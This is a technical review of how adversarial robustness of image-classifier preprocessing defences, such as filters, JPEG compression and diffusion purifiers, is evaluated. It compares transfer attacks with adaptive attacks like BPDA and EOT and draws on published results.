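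Evaluators comparing several systems can test only on images that all of them classify correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* so that existing errors would not be counted as successful attacks. However, they list clean accuracies between 87.0% and 97.8% in their purifier tests, when every figure on such a subset should be 100%. Some of the successes there may therefore be ordinary errors. The rule also tends to select easy images, so accuracy on the subset will probably overstate accuracy on the full test set.

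### Randomised pipelines

If g is random, F may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Suppose it errs on 10% of draws. An evaluator who runs the pipeline once has a 10% chance of recording a success. If the evaluator runs the same pipeline on the same image ten times and counts any error as a success, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The appropriate rule depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until the system makes a mistake. This attacker needs no gradients and sees only the final label. If the system is right with probability p on each independent draw, it is right on all N draws with probability pᴺ. Repetition doesn't help against a deterministic system,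 which gives the same answer every time. An upload filter that allows unlimited attempts faces this kind of attacker, while the single-draw rule is a closer fit for a system that processes each image only once.

The evaluator has to run each attacked image several times, because accuracy from a single draw does not show how accuracy changes when the attacker can retry. Suppose two pipelines both score 90% on one draw over 1,000 attacked images. The first has a 10% chance of misclassifying each image on each draw, so after ten draws only about 35% of the images have been classified correctly every time. The second always classifies the same 900 images correctly and the same 100 incorrectly, so its score stays at 90% however often the attacker tries.

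Any-draw scoring also inflates the error rate on clean images. A pipeline that errs on 5% of draws for a clean image will make at least one error in ten draws 40% of the time. The fair comparison for a 65% attack success rate over ten draws is therefore 40%, since using the 5% error rate from one draw would overstate the attack's effect. Lucas and colleagues showed the effect of repetition on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the labels into votes. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote, but stayed level for a version that reused the same noise every time.

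The same effect can appear in a plot of an attack's progress. *Keep It Real* plots two curves for its attack on the diffusion purifier: the accuracy at each step, and the share of images that the system has never misclassified up to that step. The second curve can never rise, and with a random purifier it would fall even if the attack made no progress, because the purifier makes a new random draw at each step. The paper takes its reported accuracies from the first curve. That curve averaged 28.1% over steps 50 to 100, and its lowest single step was 21.9%, so reporting the lowest step would have reduced the result by about 6 points.

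For a random pipeline, the one-sided bound applies to probabilities. F's chance of labelling an image correctly under the worst allowed perturbation is at most its chance under δ_T. A single draw per image estimates the chance under δ_T very roughly for one image, but reasonably well for the average over a large test set. Any-draw scoring instead bounds the chance that F labels an image correctly on all N draws.

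Many random defences take a majority vote over several runs, which changes the system under test. If every error gives the same wrong label, a majority vote over three runs lowers a 10% error rate to 2.8% but raises a 60% error rate to 65%. Voting therefore makes answers more consistent, whether right or wrong, and narrows the gap between single-draw and any-draw scores. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* notes that one run is enough for a defence with few possible transformations, such as random resizing, while some defences use 500 or more. It also describes a stricter rule that rejects an image unless every run gives the same label. The evaluator must then decide whether a rejection counts as a correct answer, and check how many clean images the pipeline rejects.

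### Why the base classifier and the pipeline do not face the same test

Many papers on preprocessor defences print two rows under the heading "PGD", for example 0% robust accuracy for the base classifier f and 70% for the pipeline F. In both cases the attacker built the images on f, so the attack was made for the base classifier and not for the pipeline. The 70-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much robustness the preprocessor adds.

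Wang and colleagues measured how much difference this can make without any defence. They ran 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 on a ResNet-50, then tested the resulting images on three other undefended networks with different architectures. They used 500 images from a set built for the 2017 defence contest, and every network had classified all of them correctly before the attack.

| Undefended network | Share of images on which PGD built on ResNet-50 succeeded |
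|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 100.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 3.4% |
| Swin-B | 3.6% |
| ViT-B | 1.4% |

The average for the three other networks is 2.8%. ViT-B has no defence and was not trained to resist attacks, but if someone presented it as a defended version of ResNet-50, the usual table would show robust accuracy rising from 0% to 98.6%.

Other attacks fool these networks more easily. When Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with OPS, an attack designed to transfer, and still built it on the ResNet-50 with the same budget, the average success rate rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. When they built OPS on ConvNeXt-B with a budget of 16/255, it fooled ConvNeXt-B on every image, and ViT-B and Swin-B on more than 90% of images. Because of the larger budget, this second result is only indirect evidence about 4/255, but it is hard to reconcile with the networks being robust.

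A pipeline F shares more with its base classifier f than ViT-B shares with ResNet-50, because F contains the network the attacker used. If the preprocessor g changed nothing, transfer-PGD would succeed on F as often as on f. A high score for F therefore shows that g interferes with these images. It doesn't show whether g would stop other attacks too or only makes this one fail, as switching to another architecture does.

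Another pair of networks from the same study, the ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, shows the size of the gap. PGD built on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, while PGD built on the adversarially trained network itself fooled it on 32.2%. An evaluator who ran only the transfer test would have reported 99.6% robust accuracy for a network whose worst-case robust accuracy on those images was at most 67.8%. Adversarial training had made the network more robust than the ordinary one, but the transfer test greatly exaggerated the improvement.

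Wang and colleagues correct for such differences by dividing the transfer success rate by the success rate of an attack built on the target itself. For this pair the ratio is 0.4/32.2, so the transferred attack succeeded about 1% as often as the same method did when built on the target. Computing the ratio for a preprocessor defence would require an attack on the full pipeline, which a table that reports only transfer-PGD does not include.

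Carlini made the same complaint about DEEPSEC, whose evaluators described their tests as white-box. He argued that white-box testing required running each attack with direct access to each defended model, even if the attack's code stayed unchanged. He accepted that testing whether attacks transfer from undefended models to defended ones might be of some interest, but wanted the conclusions limited to such attacks. Carlini and colleagues do recommend using the undefended baseline to generate transfer attacks, alongside attacks on the defence itself.

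A fair comparison would use the strongest attack the evaluator can build against each system, because two systems with the same transfer-PGD score can differ widely under a stronger attack. Suppose two pipelines share a base classifier that scores 0% under PGD, and both score 70% under transfer-PGD. If an attack through the full pipeline then lowers the first to 65% and the second to 0%, the first preprocessor may have made the classifier considerably harder to attack, while the second has added no worst-case robustness.

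## Why a perturbation built on the base classifier can fail behind the preprocessor

Transfer-PGD can miss a pipeline's weaknesses because it raises the loss of the base classifier f on the raw image, whereas the pipeline F makes mistakes when the loss of f is high on the output of the preprocessor g. A perturbation that raises the loss on the raw image may barely change the loss on g's output, or may lower it.

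### The pipeline's loss to first order

For a small perturbation δ, a smooth preprocessor is almost linear:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + J · δ

J is the Jacobian of g, a matrix with a row for each output pixel and a column for each input pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which one output pixel changes as one input pixel increases. The classifier therefore receives g(x) shifted by about Jδ, and the pipeline's loss changes by about

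∇L(f)ᵀ · J · δ

where ∇L(f) is the gradient of f's loss at g(x), the image that reaches the classifier.

To first order, the best perturbation within a budget of ε per pixel moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its entry in Jᵀ∇L(f). Transfer-PGD leaves out J and uses f's gradient around x instead of around g(x). If g returns every image unchanged, transfer-PGD and an attack on the full defence choose the same δ. Otherwise, g may remove transfer-PGD's changes, or f's gradient at x may point in a different direction from its gradient at g(x).

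The approximation fails for discontinuous preprocessors. If a preprocessor rounds colours to eight levels, a small change that crosses a rounding threshold moves the output by a whole level. The Jacobian is zero almost everywhere, so the approximation predicts no change.

### A preprocessor that averages pairs of pixels

The four-pixel classifier computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ − 1.7 and assigns the correct label when the score is positive. Suppose g replaces pixels 1 and 2 with their average, and does the same with pixels 3 and 4. The clean image already has equal values within each pair, so g leaves it unchanged.

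| Image entering the pipeline | Image after averaging | Score on f alone | Score on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Transfer-PGD: (0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Every pixel lowered by 0.1: (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Transfer-PGD darkens one pixel in each pair and brightens the other by the same amount, so Jδ is zero and f receives the clean image. Through the pipeline, each pixel has a weight of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The best attack therefore lowers all four pixels by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.4. On a test set of images like this one, the pipeline would have 100% robust accuracy under transfer-PGD and 0% in the worst case.

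More steps or restarts would not help, because every run on f ends in the same corner. A larger budget would not help either, since the pipeline's score stays at 0.3 even when the pixels reach the ends of the scale. Darkening all pixels equally was also within the budget and also fools f, but it lowers f's score by only half as much as the alternating pattern.

The averaging gives some protection. Fooling f alone takes a budget of just over 0.0375, and fooling the pipeline takes just over 0.075. At a budget of 0.05, no attack could break the pipeline on this image, so transfer-PGD would correctly indicate that it is robust. At 0.1, an attack could break it, but transfer-PGD would still indicate that it is robust, with the same score of 0.3.

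### Cancelled patterns in photographs

Averaging removes differences between neighbouring pixels, which are high-frequency patterns, and keeps broad changes in brightness. Many real preprocessors work similarly. According to *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020), most defences that use frequency filters or JPEG compression are based on the assumption that adversarial perturbations lie mainly in the high frequencies. *Guessing Smart* (2018) observes that most attacks produce high-frequency patterns, and that most of the winning defences in the 2017 NIPS contest filtered them out.

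In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested attacks that avoid these patterns. They attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network using a momentum version of PGD with a budget of 16/255. In some runs they restricted the perturbation to low frequencies, for example the lowest 18% of frequency components. They then placed the preprocessors from the contest's top four defences in front of the same network: the guided denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations, and a median filter. The attack never used a gradient through any of these preprocessors.

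Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies gave no advantage in ten-step untargeted attacks on the bare network. Behind the preprocessors, the low-frequency images succeeded far more often than the unrestricted ones, and the winning denoiser gave no protection against them. Restricting the attack to a similar number of middle, high or random frequencies worked less well, so the smaller search space can't explain the gain. These results closely fit the averaging example, since some perturbations that fooled f also survived g, but ordinary PGD tended to find others.

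A budget of 16/255 is large enough for people to see the low-frequency patterns. Sharma and colleagues also found no benefit on CIFAR-10, where the images are only 32 pixels across and contain fewer frequencies, although that test used an adversarially trained network without a preprocessor. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) supports the main result with a different kind of attack, which uses only queries to the defended system. Its low-frequency version consistently got past image transformations, while the ordinary version failed to find perturbations too small to see.

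### When the preprocessor moves the image

A preprocessor can defeat transfer-PGD without removing any of the perturbation. The four-pixel classifier can't illustrate this because its gradient is the same everywhere, so this example uses a one-pixel classifier f with the score |x − 0.5| − 0.03 and a preprocessor that adds 0.1. A clean pixel of 0.45 scores 0.02 on f. The preprocessor changes it to 0.55, which also scores 0.02.

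With a budget of 0.04, PGD on f raises the pixel from 0.45 to 0.49, and f's score falls to −0.02. The preprocessor turns 0.49 into 0.59, which f scores at 0.06, so the attack has increased F's confidence in the correct label. Lowering the pixel to 0.41 would have made the pipeline misclassify the input, with a score of −0.02. J equals 1 here, so the whole perturbation reaches f. The attack fails because f's gradient at 0.45, the original pixel value, has the opposite sign from its gradient at 0.55, the preprocessed value.

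Diffusion purifiers move images a long way. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Purification increased the average Euclidean distance between the attacked images and the clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. The largest change to any pixel rose from 0.031 to 0.316, about ten times the budget. A variant with a deterministic denoising stage increased the distance less, to 2.81. Purification also moved images with random noise farther from the originals, so the effect is not limited to adversarial inputs.

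These results contradict the common idea that purifiers work by bringing an attacked image back towards the original. PGD searched only within 0.031 of x on each pixel, but f then classifies a purified image far outside that range. The results do not prove that f's gradient is different at the purified image.

Liu and Wei use the same first-order expansion to separate two effects. They call the purified clean image g(x) the anchor point, and J determines how far perturbed copies spread around it. With the purifier's random noise fixed, randomly perturbed copies of an image lay 1.00 from their centre before purification and 0.24 after. The purifier moved the whole group a long way and also squeezed it together, which gives some real protection.

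### When the preprocessor is random

If g is random, J and often g(x) change with every draw. Suppose that, before the image reaches the four-pixel classifier, g shifts every pixel one place to the right with probability 1/2, wrapping the last pixel round to the front. The clean image scores 0.3 with or without the shift. The transfer-PGD image scores −0.5 without the shift but 1.1 with it, because the shift moves its darkened pixels onto the negative weights. Lowering every pixel of the clean image by 0.1 gives −0.1 in both cases. The transferred image therefore fools the pipeline on only half the draws, although the uniformly darkened image is also within the budget and fools it every time.

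Random noise has a large effect in diffusion purifiers. Liu and Wei ran PGD through the purifier twice on each image, with different noise, and found an average correlation of only 0.08 between the resulting perturbations. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% when the purifier drew new noise at test time, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. The lower figure requires an attacker who can predict the noise, which is not practical, but the gap shows how much less effective an attack is when the purifier's noise differs from the noise used to optimise it. Transfer-PGD isn't fitted to any draw of the purifier, so it is at an even greater disadvantage.

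Lucas and colleagues attributed less of the robustness to randomness and concluded that most of it came from the denoising itself. Their version of a diffusion purifier kept 88% robust accuracy with new noise each time and 67% with the same noise for every input. Alternating between just two sets of noise raised the accuracy to 83%. Their 21-point drop is not directly comparable with the other study's 48-point drop, because the two studies started from different accuracies and used different versions of PGD. Both drops are large enough to matter, and a stronger attack could still reduce the 67%.

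### When a denoiser trains on the test attack

Liao and colleagues trained their guided denoiser on images attacked through the classifier alone. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, call these oblivious adversarial examples. Because the classifier f stays fixed during training, the attacked images stay fixed too, and none is built to exploit a weakness in the denoiser. Transfer-PGD builds the test images in much the same way. A good score shows that the denoiser can handle the kind of perturbation it was trained on when it appears in new images, but is little evidence that it can handle other kinds.

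Zhou and colleagues tested three denoisers on CIFAR-10: HGD, which is the guided denoiser, APE-G, which uses a generative adversarial network, and NRP, which uses a self-supervised method. They trained HGD and APE-G on 40-step PGD images with a budget of 8/255, built on a classifier that had itself gone through TRADES adversarial training. They then put the denoisers in front of classifiers adversarially trained by three other methods and ran 40 steps of PGD through each full pipeline. Robust accuracy fell in every case:

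| Training method of the classifier | No preprocessor | APE-G | NRP | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.29% | 27.35% | 13.71% | 7.86% |
| MMA | 43.56% | 29.02% | 16.56% | 9.09% |
| MART | 48.54% | 34.34% | 21.32% | 10.97% |

Clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the bare classifier's, so it did not reveal the loss of robustness. Moving the denoisers to a new classifier cannot explain this loss, because it also occurred with the TRADES classifier they were trained with. AutoAttack left between 16% and 19% robust accuracy when a denoiser was placed in front of that classifier, compared with 44.10% for the classifier alone.

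An averaging filter can't amplify a perturbation, because if no input pixel changes by more than ε, no average of those pixels does either. A trained denoiser has no such limit, and its Jacobian can enlarge changes that never appeared in its training data. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the attacked images had an average distance of 7.51 from the clean ones, measured by adding up the pixel changes, and denoising increased this distance to 18.68. The perturbation at the input of f was therefore larger than the budget allowed at the input of F.

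Retraining HGD and APE-G on images attacked through the full pipeline recovered some, but not all, of the lost robust accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then designed their own preprocessor, with a training loss that also penalises its vulnerability to attack. In front of the first classifier in the table, it reached 41.65% robust accuracy, slightly below the 43.29% without a preprocessor. A version trained jointly with a classifier reached 43.89%. These preprocessors avoided most of the loss, but they added almost no robustness under direct PGD.

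The harm is visible here because the classifiers had some robustness without the denoiser. An ordinary classifier already scores near 0% under PGD, so adding a denoiser can hardly lower its score.

### Mapping what survives

Wang and colleagues developed a way to examine preprocessors without gradients, so that they could include JPEG compression and random purifiers. To make what they call an adversarial sensitivity map for a clean image, they

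1. run the purifier and record its output, averaged over ten runs if it is random,
2. add or subtract 16/255 at random from every pixel value and purify the result in the same way,
3. repeat this with five random patterns, and
4. compare each output with the first, treating changes of up to 2/255 as no response.

A pixel value counts as "purified" if it responds to none of the five noise patterns. It counts as "smooth" if it responds to all five in the same direction, even though the noise at that location pointed both ways. Every other location counts as "sensitive", and an attacker may still be able to use it. Comparing two purifiers' maps of these labels over 100 images measures how similar the purifiers are.

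The maps had positive similarity for every pair of purifiers tested, from simple filters to diffusion models. Stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive locations. They usually smoothed those locations and only occasionally purified them, so they seem to redirect perturbations more often than undo them. Wang and colleagues argue that an attack built through a weak purifier relies on locations that a stronger one will suppress. PGD on f alone is the extreme case because it can use every location.

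To first order, the maps roughly measure Jδ for random δ, and they depend heavily on the amount of noise. For example, the study's mean filter averages 5-by-5 blocks. Ignoring clipping, its response to noise of 16/255 exceeds the threshold about 42% of the time, so about 94% of locations count as sensitive after five patterns. With noise of 4/255, the budget in the study's main attacks, about 93% of locations would count as purified. The maps can help rank purifiers tested with the same settings, but they don't measure how much of an attack gets through.

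In a separate visual comparison on a clean image, mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression return nearly the image they were given, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. The comparison agrees with the distances that Liu and Wei measured, and suggests that f's gradient at x is more useful against filters than against diffusion purifiers. But it doesn't show that perturbations survive the filters, since the pair-averaging preprocessor returns the clean four-pixel image exactly and still cancels the whole transfer-PGD perturbation.

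### Which preprocessors transfer-PGD should overrate most

Transfer-PGD overestimates a pipeline's robustness by the gap between its robust accuracy under that attack and its worst-case robust accuracy. The gap is large only if g removes the perturbations that PGD finds on f and lets others through. The preprocessor from the earlier example halves every perturbation. This provides real protection, but the best attack on f is still the best attack on F, so there is no gap. Averaging pairs removes one kind of perturbation completely and leaves another unchanged, which produces the largest possible gap.

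The amount of random noise that a preprocessor removes is therefore a poor guide to its robustness. Liu and Wei varied the strength of a diffusion purifier, using the same purifier noise in the attack and the test. At the weakest setting, the purifier shrank random perturbations to 55% of their size, but robust accuracy was only 0.1%. At the strongest, it shrank them to 20%, and robust accuracy was 35.3%. Their theoretical analysis suggests that this is because the purifier compresses changes that make an image look unnatural but largely preserves changes from one natural-looking image to another, which an attacker who works through the purifier can look for.

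By the first-order account, transfer-PGD should do worst against diffusion purifiers, because their output g(x) is far from x, they are random, and they strongly compress noise-like patterns. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, PGD built on the bare ResNet-50 raised the error rate over that on clean images by 18 to 22 percentage points behind the mean and Gaussian filters, but by at most 4 points behind four of the five diffusion purifiers. The exceptions were JPEG compression, at 9 points, and MimicDiffusion, the fifth diffusion purifier, at 17, so closeness to the identity isn't enough to predict the result.

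Diffusion purifiers are not necessarily the most overrated defences. An attack built through a separate diffusion purifier raised the success rate by more than 50 percentage points on all eight defences, including the filters. Transfer-PGD had already broken more images behind the filters than behind the diffusion purifiers, but the stronger attack also broke most of the filtered images that had survived Transfer-PGD.

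Trained denoisers are the most likely to be badly overrated, because they are trained to remove the perturbations that transfer-PGD will use, and their training doesn't limit how they respond to others. The guided denoiser fits this prediction. It did well when Liao and colleagues attacked the classifier alone, but Athalye and Carlini later broke it by attacking the denoiser and classifier together.

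## Attacks that take the preprocessor into account

An attacker who knows the preprocessor can correct both of transfer-PGD's errors by including J and taking f's gradient at g(x). The best method depends on whether g is differentiable, how much memory it needs and how random it is. Diffusion purifiers are especially awkward because they run a large network many times and add fresh noise to every image.

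### Gradients through the whole pipeline

A direct attack runs PGD on F:

x ← Proj(x + α · sign ∇L(f(g(x)), y))

The attacker needs the weights of both g and f, and software applies the chain rule to the two together. Against pair-averaging, this attack darkens all four pixels equally and fools the pipeline.

With a filter, this costs little more than attacking f. With a diffusion purifier, the first obstacle is memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values for every denoising step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid this with gradient checkpointing:

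1. Run the purifier forwards, saving the image and the random noise at each step but none of the network's internal values.
2. Rerun the last step from its saved image and noise, and compute how the loss changes with that image.
3. Go back one step, rerun it in the same way and combine the two gradients by the chain rule.
4. Continue until the gradient reaches the image that entered the pipeline.

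This gives the exact gradient for that draw of noise. The network's internal values take up memory for only one step at a time, but the attacker has to compute every step twice. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing with 200 PGD steps and 20 noise draws per step, which comes to 4,000 gradients through the whole purifier for each image. Transfer-PGD with 200 steps needs only 200 gradients per image, and only through the classifier. Some designers now choose purifiers with few enough steps to test with full gradients. *NADD*, for example, uses 38 denoising steps.

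The 2022 evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, used the adjoint method to save memory. This method treats purification as a differential equation and gets the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim found that the adjoint method made two defences look stronger than they were. One was SODEF, whose reported robust accuracy of 57.76% fell to 49.28% with ordinary backpropagation. That is more than 4 points below the plain network, which is stronger evidence than the transfer tests gave that SODEF makes the network less robust.

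Even with exact gradients, an attack needs enough steps. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web-shop pages with exact gradients through every denoiser step, then continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages. One purifier's accuracy changed by 2.5 points, but another's fell by 15 points, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 30.

Direct attacks fail outright when g has no useful gradient, as with colour rounding. Even when gradients exist, they can be misleading, and transfer-PGD may then do better.

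### A stand-in for the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018, gets round a missing gradient. The attacker runs the real preprocessor forwards but replaces it with a differentiable function when computing the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity, which treats g as if it had returned its input unchanged:

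x ← Proj(x + α · sign ∇L(f(z), y)), with the gradient taken with respect to z at z = g(x)

BPDA requires the attacker to run g but not to differentiate it, so it works with any program that outputs an image. For example, if g rounds colours and f's loss rises with a pixel's brightness, BPDA keeps brightening that pixel despite the rounding, and the rounded value may then jump to the next level.

BPDA with the identity evaluates f's gradient at the preprocessed image but still leaves out the preprocessor's Jacobian, J. It fools the pipeline with the one-pixel preprocessor that adds 0.1, because it moves the pixel in the right direction. Against pair-averaging, it fails in the same way as transfer-PGD, because the averaging cancels every step.

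A better stand-in imitates what g does to a perturbation. For pair-averaging, any smooth function that averages neighbouring pixels would work. Attackers can also approximate only the parts of g that need it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* uses BPDA only for JPEG compression.

The identity is a poor stand-in for diffusion purifiers, which move images a long way. Lee and Kim compared published defences under BPDA and under the stronger of two attacks with gradients through the defence, or through a shortened version of it where memory ran out. All the figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

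| Defence | BPDA | Gradients through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based purifier | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, another diffusion purifier | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO, which is not a diffusion model | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA overestimated DiffPure's robust accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Many designers had treated it as the strongest adaptive attack available because it does not need the defence's gradients.

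Wang and colleagues also conclude that identity BPDA suits filters and JPEG compression but not diffusion. Their attack succeeded on 81.8% of images behind a Gaussian filter and 15.8% behind DiffPure. However, it used the same small diffusion purifier in its forward pass against every defence, so the identity always replaced that purifier's gradient and never the filter's. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

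### Averaging over random draws

If g is random, the gradient from one draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from m draws before each step:

x ← Proj(x + α · sign[(1/m) Σ ∇L(f(gⱼ(x)), y)])

where gⱼ is the preprocessor with its j-th set of random values. The attacker must be able to sample from g, and each step costs m times as much.

For the preprocessor that shifts the four pixels one place to the right half the time, the gradient of the loss is (−3, 1, −3, 1) without the shift and (1, −3, 1, −3) with it. EOT averages these to (−1, −1, −1, −1), so it darkens every pixel, which fools the pipeline on every draw. An attack that uses one draw per step switches at random between two opposite patterns, so its steps tend to cancel.

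The average has to be reasonably accurate, because all four entries are negative only if more than a quarter and fewer than three-quarters of the draws include the shift. With five draws, this happens on 62.5% of steps, and with twenty, it happens on about 96%.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, examined how often attacks on real defences need EOT. They reran published attacks on five random defences with a single draw per step, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. Against the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues, the attack still succeeded on 100% of images, with 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. Against the transformations of Guo and colleagues, it succeeded on 99.0%, with 1,000 computations instead of 30,000. A long run with small steps uses many draws, so it averages over them even without EOT.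 Unlike transfer-PGD, all these attacks included the preprocessor in the gradient, so they don't show that an attack on f alone would have worked.

EOT helped when there was more randomness. Two targeted attacks, each using 1,000 gradients, were run on a classifier that receives images with strong Gaussian noise. The attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

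Diffusion purifiers are among the more random defences. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes their robustness mainly to randomness and argues that they cannot remove adversarial perturbations. Lucas and colleagues found a smaller role for randomness, since most of their purifier's robustness remained when they fixed the noise. If the 2024 paper is right, an evaluation with too few draws of the noise will miss most of a purifier's vulnerability.

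### When the classifier learns the transformations

Random preprocessing lowers clean accuracy, so designers often retrain the classifier on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection. They call a classifier invariant if it gives every input the same label with and without the transformation, whatever the random values. If the classifier f is invariant, the pipeline F gives the same labels as f alone, so any image that fools f also fools F.

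Their one-number example, with its random shift averaging 1, shows this happening in stages. After adding the shift, the designer can move the decision boundary to allow for that average, and finally take a majority vote over many draws. With an attack budget of 1 and a noise variance of 1, their formulas give:

| System | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
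|---|---|---|---|
| No preprocessor | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, boundary moved | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Random shift, boundary moved, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

As the designer recovers clean accuracy, the share of answers that survive the attack falls back to its starting level. Gao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is strict in their setting, which covers moving the boundary and majority voting. Accuracy under attack does not change, but at a budget of 0.5 the random shift lowers it. At that budget, accuracy under attack is 69.1% for the undefended classifier, 60.9% with the shift alone, and 63.8% when the boundary is also moved.

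Experiments on photographs followed the same pattern. The BaRT defence applies several randomly chosen transformations in a row. Gao and colleagues tested it with up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, before and after fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90% and attack success to nearly 100%. With added Gaussian noise, fine-tuning also weakened the defence, but less completely.

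For transfer-PGD, the argument implies that the gap between f and F should shrink as invariance grows, provided the attacker uses the fine-tuned classifier as f. A large gap means that f is not invariant to g on the attacked images, though it may still be invariant on clean ones. Purifiers are meant to produce this combination, since they should preserve the predicted label of a clean image and change that of an attacked one. Gao and colleagues list this as one way a future defence might escape the trade-off. They also say that understanding DiffPure would take substantial further work, so their theorem does not settle the case of diffusion purifiers.

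### A cheaper purifier as the surrogate

When the real purifier is too large to differentiate, an attacker can compute gradients through a smaller one. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. Lee and Kim's surrogate process adds as much noise as the defence does but removes it in fewer steps. The attacker backpropagates through this shorter process, then runs the finished images through the real pipeline.

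BPDA keeps the real purifier in the forward pass, whereas this attack uses the surrogate purifier in both the forward and backward passes. This makes it a transfer attack, like transfer-PGD, but it is built on a system that resembles F much more closely than f does. The attacker needs the exact classifier or a close substitute, and a diffusion model trained on similar images.

Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating through the full defence if memory allows, and otherwise using the surrogate rather than the adjoint method. They also recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers. With surrogate gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, report a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where their own purifier scored 75.83% under AutoAttack and 62.13% under PGD with EOT.

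### Attacks that only query the pipeline

An attacker without gradients can submit images to the pipeline and use the labels it returns to search for an adversarial example. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single preprocessor can make the best such attacks up to seven times less effective than on the classifier alone. They attribute this to most preprocessors mapping many different inputs to the same output. Pair-averaging, for instance, returns the same image however strong the alternating pattern is, so the attacker learns nothing from queries that vary only this pattern.

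An attacker can account for the preprocessor by searching only among changes that survive it. For example, if the pipeline crops the image, the attacker can leave the discarded border unchanged. Sitawarin and colleagues built attacks that do this for known preprocessors, and these outperformed versions that didn't account for preprocessing. They also added a procedure for identifying an unknown preprocessor from the pipeline's outputs. The preprocessors they consider include cropping, resizing, colour reduction and JPEG compression.

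*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) applies the idea to the step that shrinks an image to the classifier's input size. Its query attack targets the scaling algorithm, any scaling defence and the classifier together. Most of the scaling defences it tested proved ineffective.

Diffusion purifiers are much less convenient to attack. Fresh noise can change the label between two identical queries, which misleads the search, and Gao and colleagues list attacks with few queries among the settings where random preprocessing does help. Running the purifier for each query also takes time. With batches of 32 images, Dou and colleagues measured DiffPure's running time at 12.39 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 81.54 seconds on ImageNet. An evaluator has to do all of this computation, but an attacker querying someone else's service does not.

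### DiffPure's robust accuracy from 2022 to 2026

The original evaluation of DiffPure reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients and a budget of 8/255. Each later evaluation changed the gradients, the attack or the scoring. *DiffAttack* (2023), for example, added a loss on the purifier's intermediate images.

| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
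| DiffPure's designers, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with EOT, surrogate process | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack*, 2023 | Extra loss on intermediate images | 46.88% |
| Listed by Dou and colleagues, 2026 | PGD with EOT, exact gradients, larger classifier | 42.20% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | APGD with EOT, exact gradients, scored on one purification | 45.69% |
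| Du and colleagues, 2026 | The same, scored on 50 purifications together | 42.75% |

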